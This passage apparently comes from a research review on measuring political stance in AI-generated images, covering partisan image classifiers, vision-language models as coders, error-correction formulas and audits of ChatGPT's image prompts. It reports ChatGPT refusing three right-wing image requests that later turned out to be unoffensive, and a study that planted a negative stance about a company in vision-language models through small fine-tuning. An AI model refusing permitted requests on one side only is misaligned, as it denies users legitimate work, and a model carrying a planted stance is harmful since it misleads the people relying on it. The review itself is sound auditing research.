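*Understanding the Political Ideology of Legislators from Social Media Images* (Xi, Ma and colleagues, 2019) applied the same approach to politicians, with party as the label. The researchers collected 296,461 Facebook images from 319 members of the US Congress. The two parties differ in their shares of women and non-white members, so a model could have inferred the party from a politician's appearance. To prevent this, they used only white men, 68 from each party, with 150 randomly chosen photographs each. They removed infographics, which Democrats posted more often. They also put each politician's photographs entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that the model couldn't succeed by memorising his face or his office.

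The model identified a politician's party from a single photograph 59.3 percent of the time. When Xi and colleagues averaged its scores over all of a politician's photographs, accuracy rose to 82.4 percent. Averaging works because each photograph carries a little information about the party and the random errors largely cancel. An auditor who averages scores over a hundred generated images gets the same benefit, but if the classifier responds slightly to something irrelevant, such as a coastline, averaging will make that response look like a solid political lean.

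The politicians' average scores also correlated at 0.67 with a standard left–right measure based on their votes in Congress. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between the parties. The correlation was 0.26 among Democrats and 0.23 among Republicans, so the scores accounted for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in voting within each party.

Xi and colleagues then tested people on 272 of the photographs, with fifty raters for each. The raters' majority vote was right 61.0 percent of the time and the model 63.6 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. They made different mistakes:

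- People associated a yacht with wealth and attributed a Democrat's photograph to a Republican. They also tended to take non-white people in a picture as a sign of a Democrat.
- The model classed a group in red T-shirts as Republican, although the logo on the shirts belonged to the housing charity Habitat for Humanity. It also couldn't read slogans such as "End Racial Profiling".
- Both misjudged Democrats who appeared with military officers.

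These are mistakes only if the politician's party is the right answer. A Democrat who poses with officers may want voters to see him as strong on defence. If so, the people who took him for a Republican picked up the message he meant to send.

*Examining Similar and Ideologically Correlated Imagery in Online Political Communication* (Joshi and Buntain, 2021) extended this work to 486,604 images that members of Congress had posted on Twitter, and kept the infographics. Its predictions correlated with voting at 0.85 overall, 0.53 among Democrats and 0.29 among Republicans. Liberal politicians posted more infographics and pictures of documents, while conservatives posted more flags, football games and Fourth of July scenes. An image's format therefore helps predict ideology, so a model trained on these posts might score an infographic about manufacturing jobs in Oklahoma as liberal, even though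 it could serve either party.

All of these classifiers are now outdated. Like the image classifiers tested on ImageArg's tweets, they were built on object-recognition networks, which handle slogans and symbols badly. The problem with their labels is separate, and a stronger model trained on the same labels would still have it.

### Adding a smile

A more recent method changes one feature of a picture and measures how much the predicted source changes. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (Mosaffa, Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) uses it to study how news outlets portray politicians. The data are 63,188 single-face photographs of 30 American politicians from 20 outlets between 2011 and 2021.

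Mosaffa and colleagues explain why the simplest approach, counting how often each outlet shows each politician smiling, can mislead. Suppose Fox News runs more pictures with American flags in the background, and politicians smile more at the formal events where flags are displayed. Fox would then have a high count of smiles even if its editors had no preference for smiling pictures.

The method avoids this in three steps. First, Mosaffa and colleagues chose three photographs of each politician with a neutral expression and used an image-editing tool to add a smile. The background, lighting, clothing and pose were meant to stay the same, and they found no significant change in features such as brightness and colourfulness.

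The researchers trained a model to predict which outlet had published a picture from the image, the topic of the headline, the date, and the politician's name and party. It was right 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing and 16.7 percent for a version without the images. They treat these predictions as evidence of editors' preferences by assuming that outlets covering the same event choose from nearly the same pool of agency photographs. Under that assumption, if two outlets run different pictures of the same speech, the difference reflects what each prefers.

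Finally, they ran both versions of each picture through the model with the same article details, and calculated:

slant = log(P(outlet | smile) / P(Reuters | smile)) − log(P(outlet | neutral) / P(Reuters | neutral))

Here P is the model's predicted probability that a given outlet published the picture, and the news agency Reuters is the neutral baseline. A positive slant means the smile makes the outlet more likely relative to Reuters. Any preference for smiles that the outlet shares with Reuters cancels out. The polarization between two outlets is the difference between their slants, which equals the result of the formula with the second outlet in place of Reuters.

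One example is a photograph of an unsmiling Donald Trump published by the *Washington Post*. The model gave the *Post* a probability of 30.98 percent and the *Daily Mail* 2.89 percent. When a smile was added, the *Post* fell to 3.32 percent and the *Daily Mail* rose to 20.97 percent. The logarithm of the ratio of the *Daily Mail*'s probability to the *Post*'s therefore rose from about −2.4 to 1.8, giving the picture a polarization score of 4.2.

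The averages over many articles are much smaller. For Republican politicians, the slant was 0.43 at the three most Republican-leaning outlets and −0.45 at the three most Democratic-leaning ones. For Democratic politicians, the figures were −0.38 and 0.43. A slant of 0.43 means a smile raises an outlet's odds relative to Reuters by about half.

To validate the method, Mosaffa and colleagues gave each outlet a single score, its slant for Republicans minus its slant for Democrats, and compared this with measures of media slant that don't use pictures. Across the 20 outlets, the score correlated at 0.81 with media bias ratings from the company AllSides, at 0.79 with a measure based on which Twitter users share an outlet's stories, and at 0.55 with a third measure. An earlier visual measure by Levi Boxell, which used standard software to extract facial expressions, correlated only weakly with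 the Twitter-based measure, though this comparison covered just eleven outlets.

This is good evidence that the scores track the politics of outlets, but it doesn't show that a reader would notice the slant in any one picture, and Mosaffa and colleagues did not test effects on readers. The editing tool might also leave traces in the smiling version that affect the predictions. If those traces shifted an outlet's slant equally for every politician, subtracting one party's slant from the other's would remove the shift, so the score for an outlet is less vulnerable to this problem than the slant for a single politician. A smile can make a senator who supports gun control look likeable, but it is not an argument for gun control, so an audit of contested issues would need to vary something else, such as whether a picture of the border includes children.

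### Where source and stance come apart

In the Facebook photographs that Xi and colleagues studied, image-labelling software found livestock in 0.15 percent of the Republicans' pictures, or about fifteen photographs at most, and in 0.01 percent of the Democrats'. A classifier that had learned only these rates would score a picture of cattle as more than 90 percent likely to be Republican. That would be a reasonable prediction of the source, but the picture has no political message, and the most likely explanation for the difference is that more of the Republicans represented places with ranches.

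The sea, which appeared in 1.3 percent of the Democrats' pictures and 0.3 percent of the Republicans', is harder to interpret. Xi and colleagues take such scenes as a sign of concern for the environment. That may be right, but Democrats also represent much of the American coast, and politicians from coastal districts are likely to be photographed by the sea whatever their views on the environment. Comparing Democrats and Republicans from the same stretch of coast would help separate the two explanations.

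Ordinary supporters differ in similar ways. *How Polarized Have We Become?* (2017) found that Twitter users who followed Donald Trump posted relatively more pictures of sports and cars, while Hillary Clinton's followers posted relatively more pictures of crowds and cartoons. A classifier trained on such posts would label a generator Republican for putting a pickup truck in its illustrations, even if they accompanied an article about road repairs.

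Labelling images by publisher can also obscure a stance that is obvious to any viewer. Thomas and Kovashka acknowledge that a left-leaning outlet may publish a right-leaning image to criticise it. If a right-leaning outlet prints an anti-abortion poster to promote it and a left-leaning outlet prints the same poster to condemn it, the poster receives both labels.

A source label is a fair proxy for stance when the sources take consistent sides and show the same subject. Two campaigns' pictures of the same candidate at the same debate probably differ because the campaigns want different things. But pictures of "immigration" from two outlets may differ because one covers the border and the other covers farm work. The choice of topic can itself be political, but a classifier trained on these pictures learns topics. A classifier trained on politicians' own posts can also learn where the politicians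 live and who lives there. Xi and colleagues controlled for the politicians' own race and sex by comparing white men, but the Democrats' photographs still included more women and non-white people.

Source labels suit whole articles better than pictures. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) compared the individual ratings of 34,737 news articles with the ratings of their outlets, and the two differed in only 3.11 percent of cases. But an article has hundreds of words in which to take a side, while a photograph of the White House can illustrate almost any article. Even for text, Baly and colleagues worried that a model would learn an outlet's style instead of its ideology, so they tested on outlets absent from the training data. When Thomas and Kovashka left one source at a time out of training, accuracy on that source fell by between 0.4 and 5.7 points. They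 regard this as slight, but accuracy on Breitbart fell from 60.7 to 56.6 percent, which is not far above guessing.

A classifier can even identify an image's source without using what the image depicts. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to tell which of three large web collections an image came from. It was right 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing, and they concluded that it had learned meaningful patterns. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspected that the images' original sizes were responsible, because resizing an image leaves faint traces in its pixels. They tested similar classifiers on computer-made textures that depicted nothing. Of 1,000 textures at 100 × 100 pixels, the classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 to the collection in which that size was most typical.

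When Saleknia and Sabokrou instead grouped the real images by content, without using the source labels, the groups matched the collections only 47 percent of the time. They conclude that the collections barely differ in content. That may go too far, because a simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 67 percent, so a smaller but real difference could remain. The warning still applies to news images, because outlets size and compress pictures in their own ways, which could account for some of a classifier's success.

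### Before scoring generated images

Another difficulty is that generated images differ from a classifier's training photographs in ways unrelated to politics. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), most of the classifiers tested distinguished generated images from real ones with over 98 percent accuracy. Image generators have changed since then, but such differences could still influence which political side a partisan classifier assigns to an image.

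Classifiers can also get worse at their original task when the images are generated. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), several models, including GPT-4V, detected violence with F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.77 on real-world images and 0.61 to 0.71 on generated ones. Many of the images they got wrong were artistic depictions or grids of pictures, which may explain the drop. Violence is easier to define than political stance, so a partisan classifier's scores could well drop more.

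An auditor should therefore test the classifier on generated images before reporting any lean. The most important test is to compare its output with human labels for a sample of the generator's pictures. The labels should come from coders of both parties, who judge each picture's stance and not its likely publisher. High accuracy on news photographs can't replace this test. The auditor can also ask the generator for pictures that openly support each side and check that the classifier separates them, although passing this test doesn't show that the classifier can detect an implicit stance.

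Other tests check whether scores change when they shouldn't. The auditor can resize and recompress a picture, or have the generator draw the same scene as a photograph and as a cartoon. If the cartoon scores further left, the classifier may be responding to a format that liberals post more often. Pictures of cattle and coastlines should score near the middle, and so should meaningless textures of the same size as the generator's output. The auditor can also cover logos, printed words and famous faces in the news photographs and measure accuracy again. Thomas and Kovashka found that their classifier relied most on logos and the faces of public figures, and an illustration of gun policy may contain neither.

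Even if a classifier passes these tests, an auditor still needs a sensible way to decide which score counts as neutral. A score of 50 percent marks the boundary between the sources in the training data, and choosing different outlets would move it. An auditor could instead compare two generators on the same requests. This would show which generator's pictures look more like one side's, but not whether either generator is neutral.

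## Vision-language models as coders

A classifier trained on partisan sources can only predict who would have published a picture. A vision-language model produces text, so an auditor can use it to label images for anything a codebook can define. At least one audit of image generators has used GPT-4V as its judge. But most studies that compare these models' labels with human labels used news photographs, propaganda or cartoons.

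### From codebook to prompt

In *Visual Framing in the AI Era*, El Damanhoury, Winkler and colleagues (2026) published the full prompt they gave to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It lists fourteen categories, such as the number of people, the camera position and the type of flag, with numbered options for each and the code 99 for "unclear". Some rules settle borderline cases. For example, a person counts if at least a quarter of the head or torso is visible. Others prevent contradictions, so a picture without people can't be coded as having a facial expression. GPT-4o had to return only the numbers, which software could put straight into a table. Each request contained the prompt and one picture, with no caption or worked examples.

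Coding images with a vision-language model is much cheaper than the older methods. Kim and Chen estimate that a conventional classifier needs 1,000 to 2,000 labelled images to learn to recognise one kind of object. With a vision-language model, the auditor writes a sentence describing the object instead. In *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News*, Arora, Yadav and colleagues (2025) used models that anyone can download to label about 500,000 news articles and their pictures in a few days. At the rate Thomas and Kovashka paid crowdworkers, three human judgments of each picture would have cost about half a million dollars.

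An auditor can also change the codebook and run everything again, which is rarely possible with paid coders. But an auditor who keeps rewording the prompt until the labels look right may be fitting it to the result they expected. Arora and colleagues reduced this risk by adjusting their prompts on one set of examples and measuring performance on another.

### Extremist magazines, level by level

El Damanhoury and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people on 7,292 images from al-Qaeda and ISIS magazines and newsletters published between 2009 and 2020. Thirteen trained coders from several countries, most with a background in communication or political science, labelled the images before GPT-4o did, with an average kappa of 0.91.

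The table groups the results by the four levels of visual framing. Both F1 and Krippendorff's alpha measure how well GPT-4o's labels match the human ones, but only alpha corrects for chance agreement.

| Level | Category | F1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denotative | People, destruction, leaders, flags | about 0.70–0.80 | about 0.40–0.60 |
| Denotative | Military role | 0.38 | about 0.30 |
| Denotative | Death | 0.52 | not given |
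| Stylistic | Camera position, distance, eye contact, posture, expression | about 0.60–0.72 | mostly 0.20–0.40 |
| Connotative | State-building | about 0.24 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Connotative | Religion, people about to die | similarly low | often near 0 |
| Ideological | Discussed but not coded | – | – |

Performance was moderate to strong for most of what the images depict and weaker for style and symbolism. Even the F1 scores in the top row overstate performance, because most images contained no leader or flag and many matches were agreements that these were absent.

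Some of GPT-4o's failures were partly due to missing context. The human coders used taglines and nearby text to tell ISIS fighters from their enemies, whereas GPT-4o had only the picture. An auditor coding generated illustrations would normally give people and the model the same information, which would remove this disadvantage.

The prompt may also have caused errors. The human coders classified 75 percent of the images as showing someone about to die, a category that includes "presumed" death, which is only implied by weapons or destruction. But GPT-4o's instructions defined one code as "no death present" and required it to skip the about-to-die question whenever it used that code. Taking that definition literally, GPT-4o could easily have applied the code to a picture of a rifle and skipped the question that the human coders had answered.

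The weak results for style are more worrying for an audit of stance. A model that correctly counts the people at a border but misjudges how the camera frames them could give nearly the same labels to an image of a siege and an image of a group of refugees.

El Damanhoury and colleagues give no agreement figure for the ideological level, but they explain why coding at that level is difficult. Muslims raise an index finger to express belief in one God, ISIS fighters used the gesture in propaganda, and two Moroccan footballers made it to celebrate. Searching for the gesture alone would return all three uses. The researchers suggest looking for combinations, such as the gesture with militants, black flags and direct eye contact.

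Human coders also connected separate images, recognising beheadings, burning cigarettes and checkpoints as parts of one message about law enforcement. GPT-4o received one image at a time, so it could not make these connections, and it would also miss a pattern across a batch of generated pictures.

### Visible features first, then the frame

Kim and Chen used GPT-4o only to label visible features, then turned those labels into a frame with a statistical formula whose weights are published. They applied this method to news pictures of Black Lives Matter protests, using two frames from the research literature. The "protest paradigm" emphasises conflict and deviance and makes protesters look illegitimate, while the solidarity frame emphasises unity and shared goals.

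GPT-4o recorded whether each of 245 pictures showed police, protesters, a clash between the two, weapons, acts of solidarity and masked officials. Ordinary image software measured colour contrast and saturation. Two people then judged which frame each picture as a whole conveyed, agreeing with kappas of 0.87 for the protest paradigm and 0.81 for solidarity.

A logistic regression connected the features to these human judgments. It calculates the probability of a frame as

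P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where each x is a feature, usually 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each b is a weight estimated from the human-coded pictures. For the protest paradigm, police had a weight of 3.45, which multiplies the odds by about 31 when the other features stay the same. A clash multiplied them by about 43. Acts of solidarity multiplied the odds of the solidarity frame by almost seven, and police cut them by 96 percent. Colour made little difference.

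Before using GPT-4o's labels, Kim and Chen ran the same prompt 20 times on 40 of the pictures and measured how consistent the answers were. Alpha across the runs was between 0.77 and 0.90, depending on the feature. The most frequent answer for each picture agreed with the human labels at kappas from 0.75 for clashes to 1.00 for police and protesters. Repeating the prompt can reveal random errors but not systematic ones. If GPT-4o mistook a security guard for a police officer in all 20 runs, its answers would be perfectly consistent but wrong. Forty pictures is also a small sample for a rare feature such as weapons.

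These kappas are far higher than El Damanhoury and colleagues' alphas because it is easier to tell whether a picture shows police than whether a gunman belongs to ISIS, and because Kim and Chen's pictures came from American news outlets covering one movement. Kim and Chen warn that researchers must check reliability again for every new subject.

The final test applied the formula to more than 1,500 new pictures. People checked 200 of them, 100 that the formula had assigned to each frame. Accuracy was 93 percent for the protest paradigm and 92 percent for solidarity. But the check left out pictures assigned to neither frame, which probably include the most ambiguous ones, such as a blurred crowd or the back of one protester's head. Accuracy on a random sample would probably be lower, and a generator's bland illustrations might resemble the omitted pictures.

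Kim and Chen worry that GPT-4o, if asked directly for a picture's frame, might call it an example of the protest paradigm just because it contains police. Their own formula could make a similar mistake, because it would still give a picture of officers kneeling beside protesters the full weight for police, though the acts of solidarity might offset some of it. An auditor can at least see that weight, while the reasons GPT-4o gives for a direct answer may be rationalisations. To use the method on gun policy or abortion, an auditor would need new features and a few hundred pictures that people had coded for stance.

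### Frames in half a million articles

Arora and colleagues instead asked whether news pictures carry the same frames as the articles they illustrate. They collected articles from American outlets across the political spectrum between May 2023 and April 2024, then used Mistral-7B to label the text and Pixtral-12B to label the pictures. Both models could assign more than one frame from a list of fifteen that apply to any issue, including economics, morality, crime, security and public opinion.

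While testing the prompts, the researchers noticed that Pixtral applied the economic frame whenever someone wore professional clothes, apparently because it associated suits with wealth. They told it not to. They could make this correction only because they had read the model's explanations and recognised the error. A less obvious association between clothes, skin colour or setting and a political frame might have gone unnoticed.

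No dataset of news pictures with frame labels existed, so two of the researchers coded 600 images themselves. They agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.393. They then pooled their labels, and Pixtral had at least one frame in common with the pool for 84.2 percent of the images. This test is generous, since Mistral passed the same kind of test on 95.7 percent of articles with an F1 score of only 0.50. The picture labels are therefore better suited to comparing large groups of articles than to judging any one image.

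The models found an average of 3.6 frames in an article and 1.3 in its picture. In coverage of immigration, the text dealt more with crime, economics and relations with other countries than the pictures did. The pictures more often showed migrants in camps (capacity and resources in the codebook) or people giving speeches (public opinion). Right-leaning outlets used the security frame more than other outlets did, in both text and pictures.

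An image's frame doesn't reveal its stance. A picture of soldiers at a border fits the security frame whether the accompanying article calls for more soldiers or objects to them. An audit using these fifteen frames could show that a generator nearly always illustrates immigration as a security matter, but it would need another question to determine the pictures' political stance.

### Drawing an article's stance

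Lee, Han and Park (2026), in *Visual Framing for News Stance Detection via Image Generation*, present VFStance, a system that generates an image to help determine the stance of an article. The usual procedure is to determine the stance of an existing image.

The method works in three stages. First, Google's model Gemini 3 Flash reads the article and writes a specification covering all four levels of visual framing. An image generator then draws a picture from the parts about content and style. Finally, a vision-language model reads the article and the picture together and labels the article as supportive, neutral or oppositional. In one example, for an article about South Korea's "Yellow Envelope" labour bill, the specification requires a subcontracted worker, a glowing yellow envelope and rusty chains breaking off the worker's wrists, and it prohibits flames and damaged buildings.

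Lee and colleagues tested the system on Korean news articles with human stance labels. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash with different inputs.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Publisher's photograph only | 46.0% |
| Article only | 71.2% |
| Article and publisher's photograph | 71.9% |
| Article and a picture generated without the framing scheme | 72.1% |
| Article and written framing specification | 73.0% |
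| Article and VFStance picture | 74.6% |

The specification alone accounts for about half of the improvement over the article. The picture adds a little more, perhaps because it forces the system to turn scattered hints into a few visible things. Gemini models wrote the specification and drew the picture, but Claude and GPT models also did better with the generated pictures than with the article alone, which suggests that the improvement isn't just due to one Gemini model reading another's output well. The improvement came from articles that took a side. Performance on neutral articles fell slightly, and this may be because pictures designed to bring out a stance make those articles look partisan.

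When the researchers also sent the generator the symbolic and ideological parts of the specification, accuracy fell from 74.6 to 72.2 percent. Leaving those parts out of the first stage also lowered accuracy, to 73.9 percent. The abstract levels helped in deciding what to draw but not as drawing instructions. This is consistent with the possibility that prompt rewriting could determine a picture's stance through concrete details alone, without any political words.

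The stance labels applied to the articles rather than the images, much as ImageArg's applied to whole tweets. The low figure for publishers' photographs therefore doesn't show that news pictures convey little about politics.

The researchers also tested whether the pictures help people identify an article's stance. They showed 200 South Koreans the headlines and opening sentences of nine articles, three for each stance, with one of four visual treatments. Participants identified the stance correctly 37.8 percent of the time with a VFStance picture, 30.7 percent with text only, 30.2 percent with a picture generated from a simple prompt and 28.0 percent with the publisher's photograph. VFStance's advantage over each alternative was statistically significant. But guessing among three equally common stances would get 33.3 percent, so accuracy was only slightly above chance with VFStance pictures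 and below chance with the other treatments.

Even pictures designed to convey a stance conveyed it weakly to people who had read only a few lines. Participants judged the article rather than the picture, and they might have done better if asked which side the picture favoured. An auditor could use the same method to create test pictures with a chosen stance and check whether human and model coders identify it.

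### Cartoons and satire

A coder who takes satire literally will often assign it to the opposite political side, as critics of the *New Yorker* cover feared readers would.

In *YesBut*, Nandy, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 2,547 two-panel pictures, of which 1,084 were satirical. In one satirical picture, the first panel shows a heartfelt message on a phone, and the second shows the sender sitting on a toilet. The best model classified 57.0 percent of the pictures correctly, slightly below the 57.4 percent it would have scored by calling none of them satirical. The prompt asked whether the combination was "EXTREMELY funny", which isn't the same as satirical, so the wording may have lowered the models' scores.

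Recognising that a picture is satirical is also easier than explaining the satire. On a separate set of 119 satirical photographs, GPT-4 identified 93 percent as satirical but explained only 46 percent correctly, and the other models explained between 11 and 23 percent. The set contained no ordinary photographs, so a model that tended to answer yes would also have got a high detection score. The explanation matters more for a political audit because the coder has to know whom the picture mocks.

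Later work found uneven improvement. *SatireDecoder* (2025) breaks the task into steps and keeps the answer whose reasoning shows the least uncertainty. Human raters scored its answers roughly 10 to 40 percent higher than those of the unaided models for correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the picture, but scores from automatic text comparison rose by only about 4 percent. In *Humor in Pixels* (2025), which tested models on online comics, Google's Gemma 3 scored 1.00 on one of five tasks for sarcastic comics and 0.12 on another, a difference that a single overall score for "understanding humour" would hide.

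These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the old failure rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. The material also differs from political cartoons. Understanding the joke about the phone takes only common knowledge, but to understand a drawing of a finance minister at a trough, the coder has to recognise the minister and know about the pensions. Until an auditor has tested a model on political cartoons whose targets are known, it is safer to have people code any generated caricatures.

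### Models with stances of their own

Human coders' politics affect how they interpret images, and vision-language models may have similar biases. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) tested for this by showing the same images to six models and comparing their responses. The images covered 19 topics, including feminism, climate change, gun control and immigration policy. For each topic, the researchers used an image generator to make ten images and wrote ten neutral questions. Each model answered every pairing of image and question ten times.

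Software grouped the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implied the other. The researchers then calculated a suspicion score for every model, image and question:

suspicion = confidence × divergence

Confidence measures how consistent a model's ten answers are in meaning. It averages the share of answers in the largest group of equivalent answers with a measure of how little the answers are spread across groups. It ranges from 0.05, when all ten answers differ, to 1, when all ten are equivalent. Divergence measures how far the model's answers differ from those of the other five models, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The score is confidence multiplied by divergence, so it is high only when a model's answers are both consistent and unusual.

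Liao and colleagues flagged 142 cases with scores of at least 0.6, about 1.2 percent of the total, and human reviewers confirmed 137 of them. InternVL2 and LLaVA-1.5 were flagged for uniformly favourable answers about feminism. LLaVA-NeXT repeatedly mentioned labour exploitation and health harms when shown McDonald's. No model reached the threshold on gun control or immigration policy.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the method can't detect a lean that all six models share. For example, all six wrote moderately negative answers about government surveillance, and the method flagged none of them. If every available model described border fences as cruel, the method wouldn't detect that lean, and taking a majority vote among several model coders wouldn't help.

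Some models also refused to answer more often when the pictures showed certain groups of people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7 percent of questions about pictures of Asian people and 49.1 percent of those about pictures of Middle Eastern people, while four of the six models almost never refused. Some of the questions were about personal qualities, which a codebook might avoid. Still, if an auditor of immigration pictures discarded those that a model refused to code, the remaining pictures would no longer represent what the generator produced.

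A stance is also easy to add to a model. Liao and colleagues trained three models on 100 negative question-and-answer pairs about a company, mixed with 100 unrelated pairs. For LLaVA-1.5, negative answers about the company rose from 7 to 85 percent on average, while answers about other companies barely changed. An auditor who downloads a modified model could therefore test it on many topics and miss the one that was altered. Steering a model politically can also change what it labels as biased, which is a reason to record the exact version used.

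None of this proves that a model with opinions about feminism will miscode pictures of feminists. Liao and colleagues studied free-form answers, and a strict codebook leaves less room for opinion. An auditor can check for miscoding with pairs of pictures that differ only in their politics. For example, if the auditor edits the signs in a picture of a rally to support the other side, the model's labels for crowd size, anger and disorder should stay the same.

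### How coder errors distort an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of a generator's pictures favour one side, and has a model label each one "leaning" or "not leaning". Two numbers describe the model's errors. Sensitivity is the share of leaning pictures that it labels "leaning", and specificity is the share of non-leaning pictures that it labels "not leaning".

Take a model with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 100 pictures of which 50 lean. It labels 45 of those 50 correctly. It also wrongly labels 15 of the other 50 as leaning, so the audit reports 60 percent instead of 50. In general:

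observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 0.3 / 0.6, which is 50 percent. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

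Labelling more pictures does not remove this error. If a generator produced no leaning pictures, this model would still label 30 percent of them as leaning, whether the auditor tested a hundred pictures or a million. Cheap machine coding can make the problem worse by allowing huge samples, which produce a very narrow margin of error around the wrong number.

Comparisons between generators are safer, but only if the model makes errors at the same rates for both. If 50 percent of one generator's pictures lean and 70 percent of another's do, the observed shares are 60 and 72 percent. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The comparison fails if 50 percent of each generator's pictures lean but one generator draws cartoons, for which the model's specificity is only 0.5. The observed shares are then 60 and 70 percent, and the auditor would report a difference that doesn't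 exist.

A coder's political lean can produce the same kind of false result. For example, a generator might make 30 left-leaning, 30 right-leaning and 40 neutral pictures. If a model correctly labels 90 percent of the left-leaning pictures and 60 percent of the right-leaning ones, and labels the rest neutral, it will count 27 left-leaning and 18 right-leaning pictures, so a balanced generator will appear to favour the left. The simple formula doesn't work with three labels, so the auditor needs a table showing how often the model gives each label to each kind of picture.

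To estimate the error rates, the auditor has people code a sample of the generator's pictures. A random sample is simplest. A sample with equal numbers of pictures for each label the model assigned, like the one Kim and Chen used for their final test, shows how often each label is right, but it doesn't directly give sensitivity and specificity. The sample also has to be large enough, because the correction magnifies errors in the estimated rates. If specificity in the example were really 0.8 instead of 0.7, the true share would be 57 percent, and if it were 0.6, the true share would be 40 percent. With only 50 non-leaning pictures in the sample, the estimate of specificity would be off by 0.1 fairly often.

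The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct. When Democrats and Republicans read the same pictures differently, the model has a different specificity for each group. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 measured against Democratic coders and 0.6 against Republican coders. The same observed 60 percent is then corrected to 50 percent using the Democratic labels and 40 percent using the Republican labels. The auditor should report both estimates.

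## Experiments that prompt image generators on contested issues

An auditor with reliable coders still has to decide what to ask the generator for, how many pictures to collect and what to compare them with. Two experiments come closest to measuring the stance of generated images across several contested issues. One tested ChatGPT in early 2024, and the other tested three meme generators. Studies of news pictures, party programmes and comics measured something other than political stance, but some of their findings affect how an audit should work.

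### One picture from each perspective

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, took their issues from a political quiz by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They told ChatGPT to stay neutral and reduce each quiz question to a theme of at most five words, which produced 19 themes, including "Government size and services", "Transgender acceptance in society" and "US military supremacy".

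For each theme, the researchers asked ChatGPT for three artistic images, one each from a "general perspective", a "left-wing perspective" and a "right-wing perspective". They specified that each image should reflect the choices of a hypothetical person with that perspective, not ChatGPT's own opinions. ChatGPT turned each request into a detailed prompt for DALL-E 3, the image generator it used at the time, and the researchers saved both the prompts and the images. They made each request in a new chat so that earlier requests couldn't influence it.

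The next step measured whether the general image was closer to the left-wing or the right-wing one. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, compared the three images for each theme and chose the political image whose message was more similar to the general image's. It then gave each political image a similarity score from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 made the same comparison using only the prompts that ChatGPT had written for DALL-E 3. Gemini couldn't compare the images because at the time it refused to analyse pictures of people and accepted only one picture per request.

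The table shows the average gap (the left-wing image's score minus the right-wing image's) with a 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the published standard errors. The last two columns give the left-wing and right-wing scores for two of the themes.

| Judge | Compared | Average gap | 95% interval | Government size | Military supremacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Images | 23.9 | 11 to 37 | 75 / 30 | 20 / 85 |
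| GPT-4 | Prompts | 26.6 | 14 to 39 | 85 / 20 | 40 / 70 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Prompts | 25.5 | 16 to 35 | 80 / 20 | 70 / 50 |

All three judges put the general image closer to the left-wing one on average, and none of the intervals includes zero. But the gap varied widely between themes. For GPT-4V, the standard deviation was about 28 points, larger than the average gap.

On government size, the general and left-wing images were colourful and showed a government in harmony with the people. The right-wing image was a sombre black-and-white scene suggesting an oppressive government that kept people poor and without services. On US military supremacy, both OpenAI models rated the general image as closer to the right-wing one. The general and right-wing images showed American aircraft carriers with advanced fighter jets, while the left-wing image showed a technological Grim Reaper among weapons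 and peace protesters. Gemini, which received only the prompts, gave a different result from the OpenAI models on this topic, on corporate profits and on Republicans' freedom of expression.

ChatGPT refused none of the left-wing requests but three of the right-wing ones, which were about racial and ethnic equality, racial disparities, and transgender acceptance. When the researchers asked why, ChatGPT replied that such an image could "propagate stereotypes, misinformation, or bias". They then requested a "moderate right-wing perspective" and used those pictures in the comparison. These were probably closer to the general pictures than unqualified right-wing ones would have been, so the substitution may have reduced the average gap.

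The refusals matter apart from the scores because a user who wanted the right-wing picture got nothing, while a user who wanted the left-wing one got an illustration. Motoki and colleagues later obtained right-wing pictures on all three themes and found nothing offensive in them. This counts against the defence that ChatGPT was only blocking offensive content, though one picture per theme isn't enough to establish what other requests would have produced. There were also only three refusals. If each were equally likely to fall on either side, all three would fall on the right one time in eight. All three concerned race or gender identity, so they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT handled requests about taxes or trade.

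### Similarity is not stance

A general picture can be neutral and still be closer to the left-wing picture than to the right-wing one. On a scale from −10 (strongly left-wing) to 10 (strongly right-wing), for example, coders might place the general picture at 0, the left-wing one at −3 and the right-wing one at 8. This would happen if ChatGPT drew left-wing views gently and right-wing views harshly, and the pictures of government size look a little like that. A conservative might agree that big government is oppressive, but would probably also want to show something hopeful, such as a thriving family business. Drawing one side's views more harshly would also be a bias, but it wouldn't mean that the general pictures lean left or right.

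The wording of the themes may also have influenced the result. Themes such as "Transgender acceptance in society" and "US military supremacy" name an outcome, so a generator that follows the wording literally will produce a picture closer to that of the side that favors the outcome. This could explain why the general picture of military supremacy was full of carriers and jets, and why the general picture was closer to the left-wing one on other themes. The researchers could test this by rewording the themes to name only a subject, such as "military spending" or "laws on gender identity".

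Asking for a "general perspective" is also odd. Motoki and colleagues asked ChatGPT to imagine a person with a general outlook and draw what that person would choose. This is closer to prompting for a third perspective than to using a neutral prompt, and the result depends on the kind of person ChatGPT represents as typical. Someone who just asks for a picture for an article might get a different image.

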